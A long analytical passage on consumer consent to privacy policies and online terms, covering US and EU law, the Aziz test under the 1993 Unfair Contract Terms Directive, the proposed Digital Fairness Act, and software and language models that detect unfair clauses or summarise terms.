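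Bambauer (2017), in *Are Privacy Policies Informational or Ideological?*, notes that California and many other states require websites to carry a privacy policy, which in practice makes disclosure the rule nationwide. About a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws by 2023. Solove (2024) writes in *Murky Consent* that these laws all rely mainly on notice and a right to opt out of the sale of personal data or its use for targeted advertising.

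A company may be able to rely on a customer's consent to its privacy policy even where she can't sue for breach of contract if it ignores the policy. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), a federal court held that broad statements of company policy don't generally support a contract claim. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2021), however, another court treated Chrome's privacy notice as part of the contract because the terms of service incorporated it.

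### What a person would have to know

Solove lists four cognitive problems with privacy self-management: people don't read privacy policies, don't understand the ones they read, lack the background knowledge to judge what they understand, and decide badly even when they have that knowledge.

People often don't read privacy policies, largely because reading them takes so long. Many also don't understand the rules. In a 2005 survey that Solove cites, 64% of respondents did not know that a supermarket may sell information about what they buy. Another question found that 75% wrongly believed a website with a privacy policy could not share their information with other companies, so a link to the policy reassured them whatever it contained.

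Lawmakers often respond by asking for plainer policies. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, tested whether wording matters to people who do read. Large, census-weighted samples of Americans read short excerpts from the policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google that were the subject of class actions. Some people read vague wording, including passages that courts had found insufficient to notify customers, and others read explicit wording. Many read closely, but the two groups did not differ in what they thought they had agreed to. Perhaps vague wording conveys enough, or perhaps people assume they have agreed to whatever the company does. Either way, redrafting a policy won't do much to change what its readers believe.

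A policy plain and short enough to understand will also leave out most of what might happen to the data. Understanding all of it would take a great deal of expertise. Solove writes on his TeachPrivacy blog that after 25 years of studying privacy, he still can't make thoughtful choices about his own. To judge one organisation, he would have to question its engineers and review its algorithms, security measures and data-transfer agreements. He would then have to do the same for thousands of others.

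Solove's evidence for the fourth problem comes from psychology and behavioural economics. People take more risks with their information when they feel in control, even if the control is an illusion, and they routinely give up data for small benefits.

People say in surveys that they value privacy, yet they trade their data for a discount. An economist might infer from this "privacy paradox" that they don't value privacy much. Solove cites the surveys in reply, but they aren't decisive, since it is easy to tell an interviewer that privacy matters. His better reply is that it is perfectly rational to fail at managing one's privacy, because the task never ends. If the effort is hopeless, people's failure to make it is weak evidence of how much they care.

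### Harmless facts that add up

Suppose someone overcame all four problems. Solove thinks she would still fail, for three structural reasons.

Too many companies collect personal data for a person to manage her privacy with each one. Solove compares her to a student whose five or six teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. She also can't manage her privacy with companies she has never heard of, such as those that buy her data from other companies.

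The combining of data, which Solove calls aggregation, is harder to see. Suppose a woman lives in a postal district of 20,000 people. She tells a grocery delivery service her district, a clothing site her sex, and a restaurant app her date of birth in return for a free dessert. For simplicity, assume the district has equal numbers of men and women, with ages spread evenly over 80 years.

| What a company knows | People who fit |
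|---|---|
| District | 20,000 |
| District and sex | 10,000 |
| District, sex and year of birth | 125 |
| District, sex and full date of birth | Her, and on average 0.34 others |

The chance that nobody else in the district shares her sex and date of birth is about 71%. Suppose a clinic publishes research records without names, but with each patient's district, sex, date of birth and diagnosis. If she was a patient, anyone who has bought those three facts from the three companies can probably find her record and read the diagnosis. She never told the companies about her health, and each disclosure was sensible when she made it. The clinic may have published its records years after she claimed the dessert.

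Solove imagines the same thing on a larger scale, with a person who gives out 50,000 pieces of data over ten years without harm. The next piece is just as innocuous, but a new algorithm combines it with the rest to infer a damaging fact that she never disclosed. Something similar happened in 2006, when a reporter identified a person from search records that the internet company AOL had released without names.

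Harm is also difficult to assess because it is often small and scattered. Solove compares most privacy violations to bee stings, since one is a nuisance but a thousand may be lethal. Some of the harm also falls on society, for instance if people stop exploring unpopular ideas because somebody may be watching. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Susser concludes that individuals shouldn't be making the decision at all where the interest at stake is social.

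It is less clear that aggregation makes the woman's consent invalid. Chomanski and Lauwaert observe that Solove's complaint that consent is "not meaningful" could mean that it has no moral force, or only that it doesn't give people control over their data. If people can validly consent without knowing everything that will follow, as with the borrowed car, the woman did permit the restaurant to store her birthday. But aggregation means that her permission can't protect her, because the harm from disclosing a birthday depends on what data other companies hold and what they will do with it.

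### People who want to share

Solove does not conclude that the law should decide for everyone, because some people like tailored advertising and want companies to track them and recommend products, and others are happy to give a website their data in exchange for free access. He gives the example of a woman with bulimia who writes publicly about her illness. She may lose job offers, but she finds the writing cathartic and hopes to help others. A law that silenced her to protect her autonomy would reduce it. The law already lets adults take risks such as smoking, playing football and working in coal mines. In what he calls the consent dilemma, people's choices about data often give them no real control, but a ban denies them the choice.

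This is a strong defence of choices that people make deliberately. The woman with bulimia knows what she is publishing and roughly who may read it, and she would be just as free to publish if the law stopped her pharmacy from selling her purchase history. The defence is weaker for data that companies collect in the background, because a person who has never thought about that collection may have no preference to respect.

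Solove also doubts that requiring people to opt in would solve the problem. Companies can make agreement a condition of the service, as Apple did with iTunes terms that filled more than fifty iPhone screens. They may also ask for broader permission than they need so that they don't have to ask again. Solove would still keep privacy notices, partly because writing one forces a company to find out what it does with data.

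### Judging the use of data directly

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, would ask whether personal information went where it should, rather than whether the person agreed to share it. Her theory, contextual integrity, holds that every setting has its own rules about information. A doctor may tell a surgeon about a patient's lump, for example, but may not tell the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2007) uses such rules to explain why some flows of information cause public outrage and others don't. The existing rules aren't always right, and passages from her book *Privacy in Context*, collected by Internet2, describe a further step of comparing the old and new practices by how well each promotes the relevant values.

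Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that better notices can't repair notice and choice, because that model assumes people can grasp all the relevant facts when they deal with each website. She wants substantive rules on what data sites may collect and whom they may share it with. Her approach handles the clinic example well, because the diagnosis moved from a medical setting to a commercial one, regardless of what the woman had clicked. It gives less guidance when a service is so new that people disagree about which setting it belongs to.

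For Bietti (2020), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, the trouble lies in the conditions under which people click. She holds that consent can make an intrusion legitimate only if

- the right in question is one that a person can give away;
- the consent does not significantly harm third parties; and
- objectionable inequalities of power have not shaped the decision.

Bietti thinks these conditions don't hold for large online platforms, so the click works as a free pass for profiling and targeted advertising. The click also does harm, because users are blamed for outcomes nobody could reasonably have chosen, and regulators who see consent as the solution stop looking for others.

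Bietti explicitly asks whether regulators should rely on clicks as the usual way to make data processing legitimate, not whether individual clicks are valid, and the worked example suggests that they shouldn't. Her third condition would be too strict for single agreements, since a patient with only one surgeon available can still consent to an operation. In 2019 Germany's competition authority prohibited Facebook from combining user data from different sources, which addresses aggregation more directly than another tick box would.

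### Europe's stricter consent

American companies may generally process personal data unless a particular law forbids it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal grounds, which include the person's consent, necessity for a contract with the person, and the company's own "legitimate interests".

If a company relies on consent under the GDPR, that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person has to give it by a statement or a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Under Article 7, a company that asks for consent in a document about other matters must make the request clearly distinguishable and use plain language. It must be able to prove that the person consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. In deciding whether consent was free, courts and regulators must give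 great weight to whether the company made its service conditional on data it didn't need. A photo app that wanted to use its subscribers' faces for advertising therefore couldn't rely on a line beside "Sign up", although such a line may be enough to form a contract in California.

One EU law requires consent for most tracking cookies, and another, the GDPR, sets the standard for that consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Midas Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) examined the cookie banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements it drew from European law. In its experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. *(Un)informed Consent* (Christine Utz and colleagues, 2019) ran experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More of them accepted tracking when offered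 a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

The small and large experiments support the same conclusion. If moving a button changes the answers of a fifth of the people asked, those answers are poor evidence of what people want. Part of the problem is poor enforcement, since many of the banners were unlawful. But Solove thinks even lawful requests wear people out, because each organisation has to ask separately for each purpose, and people who get many requests stop considering any of them. In *The Consent Burden*, Corren proposes that lawmakers estimate how much consenting a new law would require before they pass it.

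In *Murky Consent*, Solove tries to escape the dilemma. He now thinks that most consent to data use is fictitious, that reforms can't make it real, and that the law should let it authorise very little. A company with "murky" consent would have a weak licence to use the data, which regulators could easily revoke. It would also owe people four duties: to obtain their consent properly, not to thwart their reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and not to expose them to unreasonable risk. The photo app could use its subscriber's pictures to improve its search function, but probably couldn't sell its guesses about her health to an insurer.

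The proposal leaves some room for people who want to share their data, and relies less on a click. But most of the protection would come from the duties, which could apply even without a click. Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, agree that existing consent is an illusion, but object that critics of consent rarely commit to a morally defensible theory of it or consider plausible ways of making it work. In an invited reply to Solove, Elvy (2024) also looks for more meaningful consent.

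### Training on chats by default

People tell AI assistants things they wouldn't type into a shop's website, and the companies that build the assistants want those conversations as training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six leading American developers, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy statute. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The training data may include uploaded files and health or biometric information that users disclose. The study relied on the policies, which often left out essential information, so it can't establish exactly what the companies did.

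American law mostly lets the developer decide whether users can opt out of training. The state opt-outs that Solove describes mainly cover selling data or sharing them for advertising, and a company that trains its own model on its own users' chats is arguably doing neither. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, began asking people with consumer accounts whether it could train on their chats. The pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a switch for training that was already on. If users left it on, Anthropic would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Under the GDPR, leaving such a switch alone would not count as consent. A developer in Europe may try to rely on legitimate interests instead, but people then have a right to object, which is another form of opt-out.

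The default matters because few people change it. Suppose an AI assistant has a million users, 600,000 of whom would rather not have their chats used for training, and that 5% of people change a setting to match their wishes. If training is on by default, 30,000 of the 600,000 turn it off and the company trains on the chats of the other 570,000. If it is off by default, 20,000 of the remaining 400,000 users turn it on, and the company can't use the chats of 380,000 people who wouldn't have minded.

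These numbers are invented, but the two mistakes differ in kind. If the company leaves out someone's chats by mistake, she loses almost nothing, because they make no noticeable difference to the model. If it includes them by mistake, the model may be trained on what she told the assistant about a miscarriage or a debt. She can opt out later, but this usually covers only future training, and removing the effect of her chats from a finished model is difficult. The best argument for training by default is that the model might be worse for all its users if the company left out nearly everyone's chats. That could justify asking people directly, with neither answer selected in advance, but it doesn't show that those who never noticed the switch agreed.

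A user who chooses to let a company train its AI on her conversations can consent only for herself. Chomanski and Lauwaert doubt that accepting a privacy policy generally risks serious harm to others. They may be right about a shop that records what its customers buy, but people ask AI assistants for advice about a sister's drinking or a colleague's breakdown, often in detail. The sister has no account and can't opt out, so the company can protect her only by keeping such details out of the training data, whatever the user has chosen.

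## European law that judges the terms themselves

The GDPR raises the standard for consent, but a company that meets it can usually rely on what people agreed to. An older European law, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 (Council Directive 93/13/EEC), lets a court refuse to apply other clauses in the contract because of what they contain, even if the consumer clicked "I agree" beside a clear notice. It covers contracts between a business and someone acting outside their trade or profession. Because it is a directive, each EU member state has to write it into its own law.

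### What the directive covers

Under Article 3 of *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (EUR-Lex, 1993), a judge first asks whether the parties negotiated the clause individually. They did not if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore couldn't influence its substance. A business that claims a clause was individually negotiated has to prove it, and negotiating one clause doesn't exempt the rest of a standard form. Practically every clause in online terms of service is therefore open to review.

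Such a clause is unfair if it creates a "significant imbalance" between the two sides' rights and duties that harms the consumer and goes against good faith. The preamble describes good faith as dealing fairly and equitably with the consumer and taking her legitimate interests into account. The judge considers the whole contract and the circumstances in which the parties made it.

Article 5 requires written terms to be in plain, intelligible language, and if a term's meaning is doubtful, the reading that most favours the consumer prevails. Under Article 6, an unfair clause does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without the clause. A company can't avoid these rules by choosing the law of a country outside the EU if the contract is closely connected with the EU.

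An annex lists 17 kinds of clause that may be unfair, including clauses that

- exclude the business's liability for a death or injury it caused;
- inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the business performs badly;
- irrevocably bind her to terms she had no real opportunity to get to know beforehand;
- let the business change the terms without a valid reason stated in the contract; or
- hinder her from taking legal action, particularly by forcing her into arbitration "not covered by legal provisions".

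The annex is only a guide, so a judge may uphold a listed clause or reject an unlisted one. It also allows a business to reserve the right to change the terms of an open-ended contract, provided the business gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. Blockbuster's clause, which allowed changes with or without notice, would not have met these conditions.

Under Article 4(2), judges may not review the definition of the contract's main subject matter, or whether the price is fair for what the consumer gets, as long as those terms are in plain language. The photo app's subscriber can't complain under the directive that $5 a month is too much for storage. The exemption resembles the rule on salient terms in the early drafts of the American Restatement of Consumer Contracts. The exemption's boundary is uncertain, because a company can try to write a limit on its liability into the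 description of the product. Member states may give consumers more protection than the directive does, for example by letting judges review prices or negotiated clauses.

### The *Aziz* test

In July 2007 Mohamed Aziz borrowed €138,000 from a Spanish bank against his family home, to repay over 33 years. He stopped paying the following June. Under the contract, late payments carried 18.75% annual interest, and the bank could demand the whole loan if he missed any part of a payment and certify for itself how much he owed. These clauses were much harsher in combination. An €800 instalment paid a year late would cost €150 in interest, but once the bank called in the loan, interest on about €139,700 came to roughly €26,200 a year. Nobody bid for the house at auction, a court let it go for half its value, and Aziz lost his home.

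A commercial court in Barcelona asked the EU's highest court how to judge such clauses. The answer, in Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mohamed Aziz v Caixa d'Estalvis de Catalunya, Tarragona i Manresa (Catalunyacaixa)* (2013), has two steps:

1. To find out whether there is a significant imbalance, the judge works out which rules national law would apply if the contract didn't cover the point, and how much worse off the clause leaves the consumer. The judge also considers what means national law gives her to stop the use of unfair terms.
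2. To find out whether the imbalance is contrary to good faith, the judge decides whether a business dealing fairly and equitably could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the clause in individual negotiations.

For the late-payment interest, the judge had to compare the 18.75% rate with the rate set by law and ask whether it was higher than its purpose required. For the clause on calling in the loan, the judge had to consider, among other things, whether the missed payments were serious given the size and length of the loan. The Court of Justice left it to the court in Barcelona to decide whether Aziz's clauses were unfair.

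Comparing a clause with the national law that would apply without it gives judges an outside standard, which tests based on customers' expectations lack. A harsh clause can't become fair just by becoming common, because that law stays the same however many banks use the clause.

European judges know that the consumer didn't negotiate the clause, and they use an imagined negotiation to judge whether its content is acceptable. Simmons objected to hypothetical consent because showing that someone would have agreed does not show that she did, but the judges aren't trying to show that she did. They also ask a better question than American judges do under section 211(3), because in an individual negotiation someone who needs a phone could object to one clause and still get the phone.

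This step is weak because the imagined negotiation has no set price. People might accept nearly any clause for a large enough discount, so the judge has to assume an ordinary price and an ordinary consumer, and is then mostly deciding what is fair. Imagining the negotiation is still useful because it makes the judge ask whether the business had a reason for the clause that it could have given the consumer openly.

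### Why judges must raise unfairness themselves

Aziz did not appear in court when the bank applied to enforce the loan, and did not object to the order for payment. If judges considered only the arguments that consumers made, the directive would do little for people like him. The Court of Justice has therefore repeatedly held that national judges must assess whether a clause is unfair even if the consumer does not raise the issue, provided they have the necessary facts and law before them. It reasons that a consumer has less bargaining power and knowledge than a business, and may not know she has rights. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), it applied this rule when a lender sought a payment order and the borrower had not objected.

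The Roblox family lost in California partly because they had not identified any clause that was unfair in substance. A European judge who had the terms in front of her would have had to check them for unfair clauses even if the family had identified none.

In *Aziz*, the Court added that a ruling on unfair terms has to come in time to be useful. Under Spanish procedure, the judge handling the enforcement couldn't consider whether the clauses were unfair, and the judge who could had no power to pause the eviction. A homeowner could win the case after losing the home and receive only money. The Court held that the directive did not allow this.

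None of this helps a consumer whose dispute never reaches a judge. Article 7 therefore requires member states to let bodies with a legitimate interest in protecting consumers challenge clauses drafted for general use. These bodies can act against several companies in an industry at once.

### A clause about an AI assistant's output

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of six generative AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for the output. Suppose a clause reads, "You are solely responsible for the output and for any claim arising from it." No user negotiated it, and it doesn't set the price. It also goes beyond describing the product, because it decides who pays for claims, though a provider could argue that unchecked text is the main thing it sells.

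What the clause changes depends on what went wrong. National laws differ, so the middle column below is only a likely answer.

| What happens | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a false story about her neighbour and publishes it | She is liable to the neighbour | Almost no change |
| She asks for a birthday poem and prints it in a newsletter, but the assistant has copied a living poet, who claims €500 | She may owe the poet, but may be able to recover the money from the provider for a defective service | She bears the whole loss |
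| An innocent request produces something the provider forbids, and it closes her account | She has probably broken no promise | She is in breach |

The neighbour and the poet never agreed to the provider's terms, so the clause can't change what she owes them. It affects only her position against the provider, which it weakens in the cases of the poem and the closed account.

A fair provider could safely assume that she would accept responsibility for the false story. She would be much less likely to accept it for the poem, since the provider trained the model and she couldn't tell the poem was copied. The provider can reply that it doesn't know what she will do with a poem and that people should check what they publish. This is a good argument for requiring her to take reasonable care, but not for making her solely responsible. It is hard to imagine her agreeing to lose her account over output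 she didn't ask for.

The clause would probably fail as written. A narrower one that made users responsible for what they request, and for reasonable checks before publishing, would probably survive. If a judge struck out the original clause, the user might still owe the poet €500 but could try to recover it.

Pandit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at who controls the service. The provider decides how to train the model, adds hidden instructions to each request and runs filters that users can't inspect, while users can only reword their prompts. The researchers argue that making users carry all the liability when the provider promises nothing about quality creates a significant imbalance. They also think the terms fall short of good faith, partly because five of the six providers spread them over several documents.

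The argument from control is convincing, and it explains why the poem and the false story should be judged differently. But the researchers call these terms only potentially unfair, and they set aside the national laws that implement the directive. They therefore compare the user's burdens with the provider's, whereas the test in *Aziz* compares the user's position with and without the clause. This difference matters for the false story, where the user carries all the responsibility but the clause has hardly changed her position. The study gives consumer authorities good reason to investigate, as it recommends, but it can't establish that the clause is void in any particular country.

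Its objection to the Chinese company DeepSeek is stronger. DeepSeek's terms applied Chinese law wherever the consumer lived, which is hard to reconcile with Article 6.

### Doubtful clauses that stay in use

The directive has not removed such clauses from the largest companies' terms. In *Wanted: A Bigger Stick* (2016), Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak analysed the terms of online services including Google, Facebook and Twitter. According to a summary by Pandit and colleagues, they found clauses unlikely to pass the directive's test more than twenty years after it was adopted. These clauses let companies change the service or end the contract unilaterally, limited the companies' liability, or left it unclear which country's law applied.

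A company can keep using a clause that an academic considers unfair, and if it loses in court it may lose only the clause, as with unconscionable terms in America. Irish law is particularly clear that protection against unfair terms is one-sided. legalguide.ie's *Unfair Terms Issues* reproduces a provision under which an unfair term does not bind the consumer, although she may rely on it herself. This helps her only if she knows about it.

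The EU amended the directive in 2019 to require member states to set penalties. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. However, a member state may reserve penalties for clauses that its law always treats as unfair, or that a company keeps using after a final ruling against it. In a country that does so, a company can use a new and doubtful clause with little risk until somebody wins a case against it.

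Enforcement is also uneven across consumer law. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a summary written before the latest proposal, reports that the Commission blames weak enforcement, legal uncertainty and the risk that national approaches will diverge.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its response, the proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and leave the Unfair Contract Terms Directive in place. A review published in 2024 had found that both directives were still necessary.

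The proposed Digital Fairness Act is mostly about how companies get people to click. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It covers fairness in contracts only where the problem is also a commercial practice, according to techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*. A company could therefore comply with the new rules while using an unfair clause, as long as it presented the clause honestly, and a judge would still have to apply the 1993 directive to the clause.

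Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could itself investigate companies and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), this power covers infringements that harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states, containing two thirds of the EU's population. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, which is a main reason for choosing a regulation. The 1993 directive applies through national law, so action against unfair terms would stay mainly with national courts and authorities.

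The proposal is not law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to take positions when it appeared, and in late November Jones Day reported that there was no timetable. The rules would apply twelve months after the act entered into force.

Some early critics think the proposal does too little. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, credits the Commission with years of serious work and cites its estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. But she thinks the proposal still leaves too much to users. For example, platforms would have to offer tools for switching off features such as autoplay, but the features would stay on for anyone who never found the tools. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital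 Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but have doubts about the text's scope and coherence.

### Paternalism and cost

Critics can object that the 1993 directive treats adults as if they couldn't look after themselves. Someone might happily give up her right to sue in exchange for a cheaper subscription, and a judge who strikes out the clause overrides her choice.

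The directive interferes with people's choices less than this suggests. It doesn't stop anyone from paying too much or buying something useless, because Article 4(2) exempts the price and the main subject matter. It also doesn't cover clauses the parties actually negotiated. When a judge strikes out a clause, most of the people it bound had never chosen it, so the judge isn't overriding their choice.

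The objection still partly holds for the rare customer who wants the trade. A company that can't be sure of enforcing the clause has no reason to offer her the discount. It could sell two versions at two prices, as Boyack suggests for American companies, but a choice between two ready-made forms may not count as individual negotiation. Even then, a judge could fairly give that choice a lot of weight when deciding whether the cheaper version's clause was contrary to good faith.

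One objection is that companies that can't shift a risk to their customers will charge for it. How much this matters depends on the clause. For clauses on disputes the cost is probably small, as Bakos and colleagues' estimate suggested. Liability for an AI assistant's output is harder to predict. If one user in 10,000 lost €500 each year and the provider had to cover it, the cost would be five cents per user. At one in 100 it would be €5, and a free service might start charging or refuse some requests. But a clause that puts the loss on users doesn't remove it, and only the provider can make the model copy fewer poems.

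Companies also face uncertainty because the test in *Aziz* starts from national law. A clause used throughout the EU may stand in one country and fail in another, and the company may not find out until years after writing it. The annex, national lists of banned clauses and the cases that consumer organisations bring in advance all reduce this uncertainty. The directive doesn't require member states to offer companies advance rulings like those of Israel's tribunal.

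## Software that reads, negotiates or accepts terms

Consumer organisations in the EU can challenge unfair terms before any dispute arises, but someone first has to find those terms in many long contracts. Researchers have built software that searches for them. Similar software could also help the person who clicks "I agree" by summarising the terms, negotiating them, or accepting them on her behalf.

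### How software finds an unfair clause

CLAUDETTE, the best-known detector, came from a team of lawyers and computer scientists in Italy who wanted to make the 1993 directive easier to enforce. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) describe in *CLAUDETTE* how they built it:

1. The team read the terms of 50 online services, including Amazon, Spotify and Tinder, and marked eight kinds of clause. These covered limits on liability, termination, changes to the terms, removal of users' content, agreement by mere use, choice of law, choice of court and arbitration. They rated each clause as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair.
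2. Software split the contracts into sentences. The team discarded fragments shorter than five words, which left 9,414 sentences. Of these, 1,032 (11%) contained a clause that was potentially or clearly unfair.
3. A program learned from these examples which words and short phrases tend to appear in unfair clauses. "Sole discretion", "any time" and "liable for" were among the most telling.
4. Other programs learned to assign a suspect sentence to one of the eight categories, so that someone who pastes a contract into the CLAUDETTE website can see why a sentence is highlighted.

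The labels record the team's legal opinion, not a court's ruling. For example, the team rated every clause that lets a company change its terms as potentially unfair, because the Court of Justice had not yet settled the question. They rated a Dropbox sentence that sent all court cases to San Francisco as clearly unfair. A program that judges one sentence at a time can't take into account the next sentence, which exempted people whose own law lets them sue at home.

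For software that detects unfair sentences, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are labeled unfair, and recall is the share of sentences labeled unfair that the software flags. The best version of CLAUDETTE, which combined five programs by vote, had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.80.

### What the scores mean in one contract

In *Text to Trust*, Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025) used CLAUDETTE's clauses to compare three ways of applying language models. Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled clauses and adjusts all its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less computing power because it leaves those parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For zero-shot prompting, which involves no further training, the researchers gave general-purpose models a description of unfair clauses and asked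 them to classify each clause.

Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, 11 of them unfair, about the proportion in CLAUDETTE's data. OpenAI's o3-mini, used zero-shot, had a recall of 91.3%, so it would find about 10 of the unfair clauses and miss one. Its precision was 42.7%, meaning that 42.7% of the clauses it flagged were unfair, so it would flag about 23 clauses in total, 13 of them fair.

The published precision of the fine-tuned models isn't comparable with this, because the researchers tested them on a sample in which about half the clauses were unfair, which left fewer fair clauses to flag by mistake. However, each model's published scores imply how often it flagged a fair clause. For BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, the rate was about 11.5%. The last three columns of the table apply these rates to the 100-clause contract.

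| Model and method | Published precision | Published recall | Unfair clauses found | Unfair clauses missed | Fair clauses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 89.2% | 89.2% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| SaulLM-7B (trained on legal texts), LoRA | 73.6% | 97.5% | 11 | 0 | 28 |
| TinyLlama, LoRA | 89.1% | 52.5% | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 42.7% | 91.3% | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 29.3% | 89.3% | 10 | 1 | 24 |

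BERT's published precision is twice that of o3-mini, but in a realistic contract the two differ by about three false alarms. By the same calculation, the 2018 version of CLAUDETTE would find nine clauses, miss two and raise only two false alarms. Its makers trained it on clauses in their natural proportions, while Juttu and colleagues trained their models on the balanced sample, which probably made those models flag too many clauses.

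*Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison by a team that included several of CLAUDETTE's makers, found that fine-tuning worked better. It used 142 contracts and nine categories, and measured F1, a score out of 1 that combines precision and recall. A fine-tuned model specialised in legal text averaged 0.78 across the categories, compared with 0.72 for the best general-purpose model and 0.61 for a program of the 2018 kind. Even the specialised model scored only 0.56 on arbitration clauses.

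General-purpose models tend to flag sentences that have nothing to do with fairness, such as one in a meditation app's terms that names the organisation running its arbitrations. Panarelli and colleagues reduced the problem by first asking what a clause was about and then whether it was unfair.

How much false alarms matter depends on who reads them. A lawyer at a consumer agency who checks 23 clauses instead of 100 saves most of her time. A customer who spends half a minute on each of the 23 uses eleven and a half minutes, worth about 86 cents at McDonald and Cranor's figure for leisure time. That is more than the 50 cents she could expect to gain in the earlier example about whether to read.

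### Newer models and unusual clauses

Tests of newer models have mostly used other kinds of contract. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two other reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with the older GPT-4.1. The reasoning models were better at repairing invalid clauses without changing more than necessary, but less precise at detecting them. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), general-purpose models checked five confidentiality agreements against organisations' policies. Their recall was 55% to 96%, but their precision was typically 15% to 50%. Precision rose to between 48% and 84% with a system that flagged a problem only if it found evidence in the contract for every condition of a formal rule.

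The unusual clauses in a contract are the ones a customer most needs to hear about, and they may also be the ones that software handles worst. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on commercial contracts and found that they were correct significantly less often on rare or long clauses. Stronger models may well have reduced this problem, but it would be rash to assume they have solved it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predict hidden parts of 119 recent commercial contracts. All six were right about 87 of them and wrong about the same five. The study's explanation is that the models combine information from the particular contract with expectations about what boilerplate usually contains.

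Companies could also evade a detector by rewording a clause, without changing its legal effect, until the software stopped flagging it. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that small changes in a clause's phrasing can change a detector's result.

### Summaries

In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), the law professors Arbel and Becher use the term "smart readers" for tools that read, analyse and assess contracts. Such tools can shorten a text, and Arbel (2022) mentions that they can also tailor an explanation to one person and compare a contract with others.

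Arbel and Becher later tested how well language models simplify contracts and privacy policies. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, the models cut the length by 49% and turned college-level prose into text a fifth grader could read. They lost little essential information, but sometimes misstated legal terms or gave a misleading account. The professors conclude that the tools can't replace a lawyer but are useful for everyday deals in which nobody would hire one. That is a sensible standard, but even cut in half, NameDrop's 12,000 words would take about 24 minutes to read.

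*TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2025) describes a program that keeps the original terms on the screen, since only the original is binding, and shows one-sentence summaries beside them. The summaries are red if a passage favours the company and green if it favours the user. Twenty people read real terms with the program and with an ordinary web page. They found reading significantly easier with the program and were more willing to look at the original. But there was so much potentially relevant information that the program did little to deepen their understanding.

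Before building it, the researchers asked another group of 20 what they wanted to know from a service's terms. Eleven mentioned the collection and use of their data, and only three mentioned arbitration or liability. A summary tailored to what people ask about would often leave out the clauses that Kim calls latent, which matter only after something has gone wrong, so a good summary has to include some things the reader didn't ask for.

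It is less clear whether summaries change what people choose. Plaut and Bartlett's shorter agreements led more people to refuse, and Mitts's warning boxes steered some away from the worst providers, but people, not software, wrote those texts, and the choices were made in experiments. Terry College of Business' *Do you trust me now?* reports that simplified terms have both positive and negative effects on consumers' trust in a company. If so, a company that explains its terms clearly may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and so has less reason to offer a summary.

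Independent summaries can also mislead. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which small changes in a summary's framing significantly affected people's purchasing decisions. The experiment didn't concern contract terms, and the stakes were low. But a summary that calls arbitration "a quick way to settle disputes" could plausibly lead a reader to a different decision than one that calls it "losing your right to sue", though both descriptions are partly true.

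### Agents that bargain

Online customers can't negotiate terms, partly because discussing a clause with each of them would cost a company too much. Software could remove most of that cost, since programs acting for each side could exchange offers in seconds.

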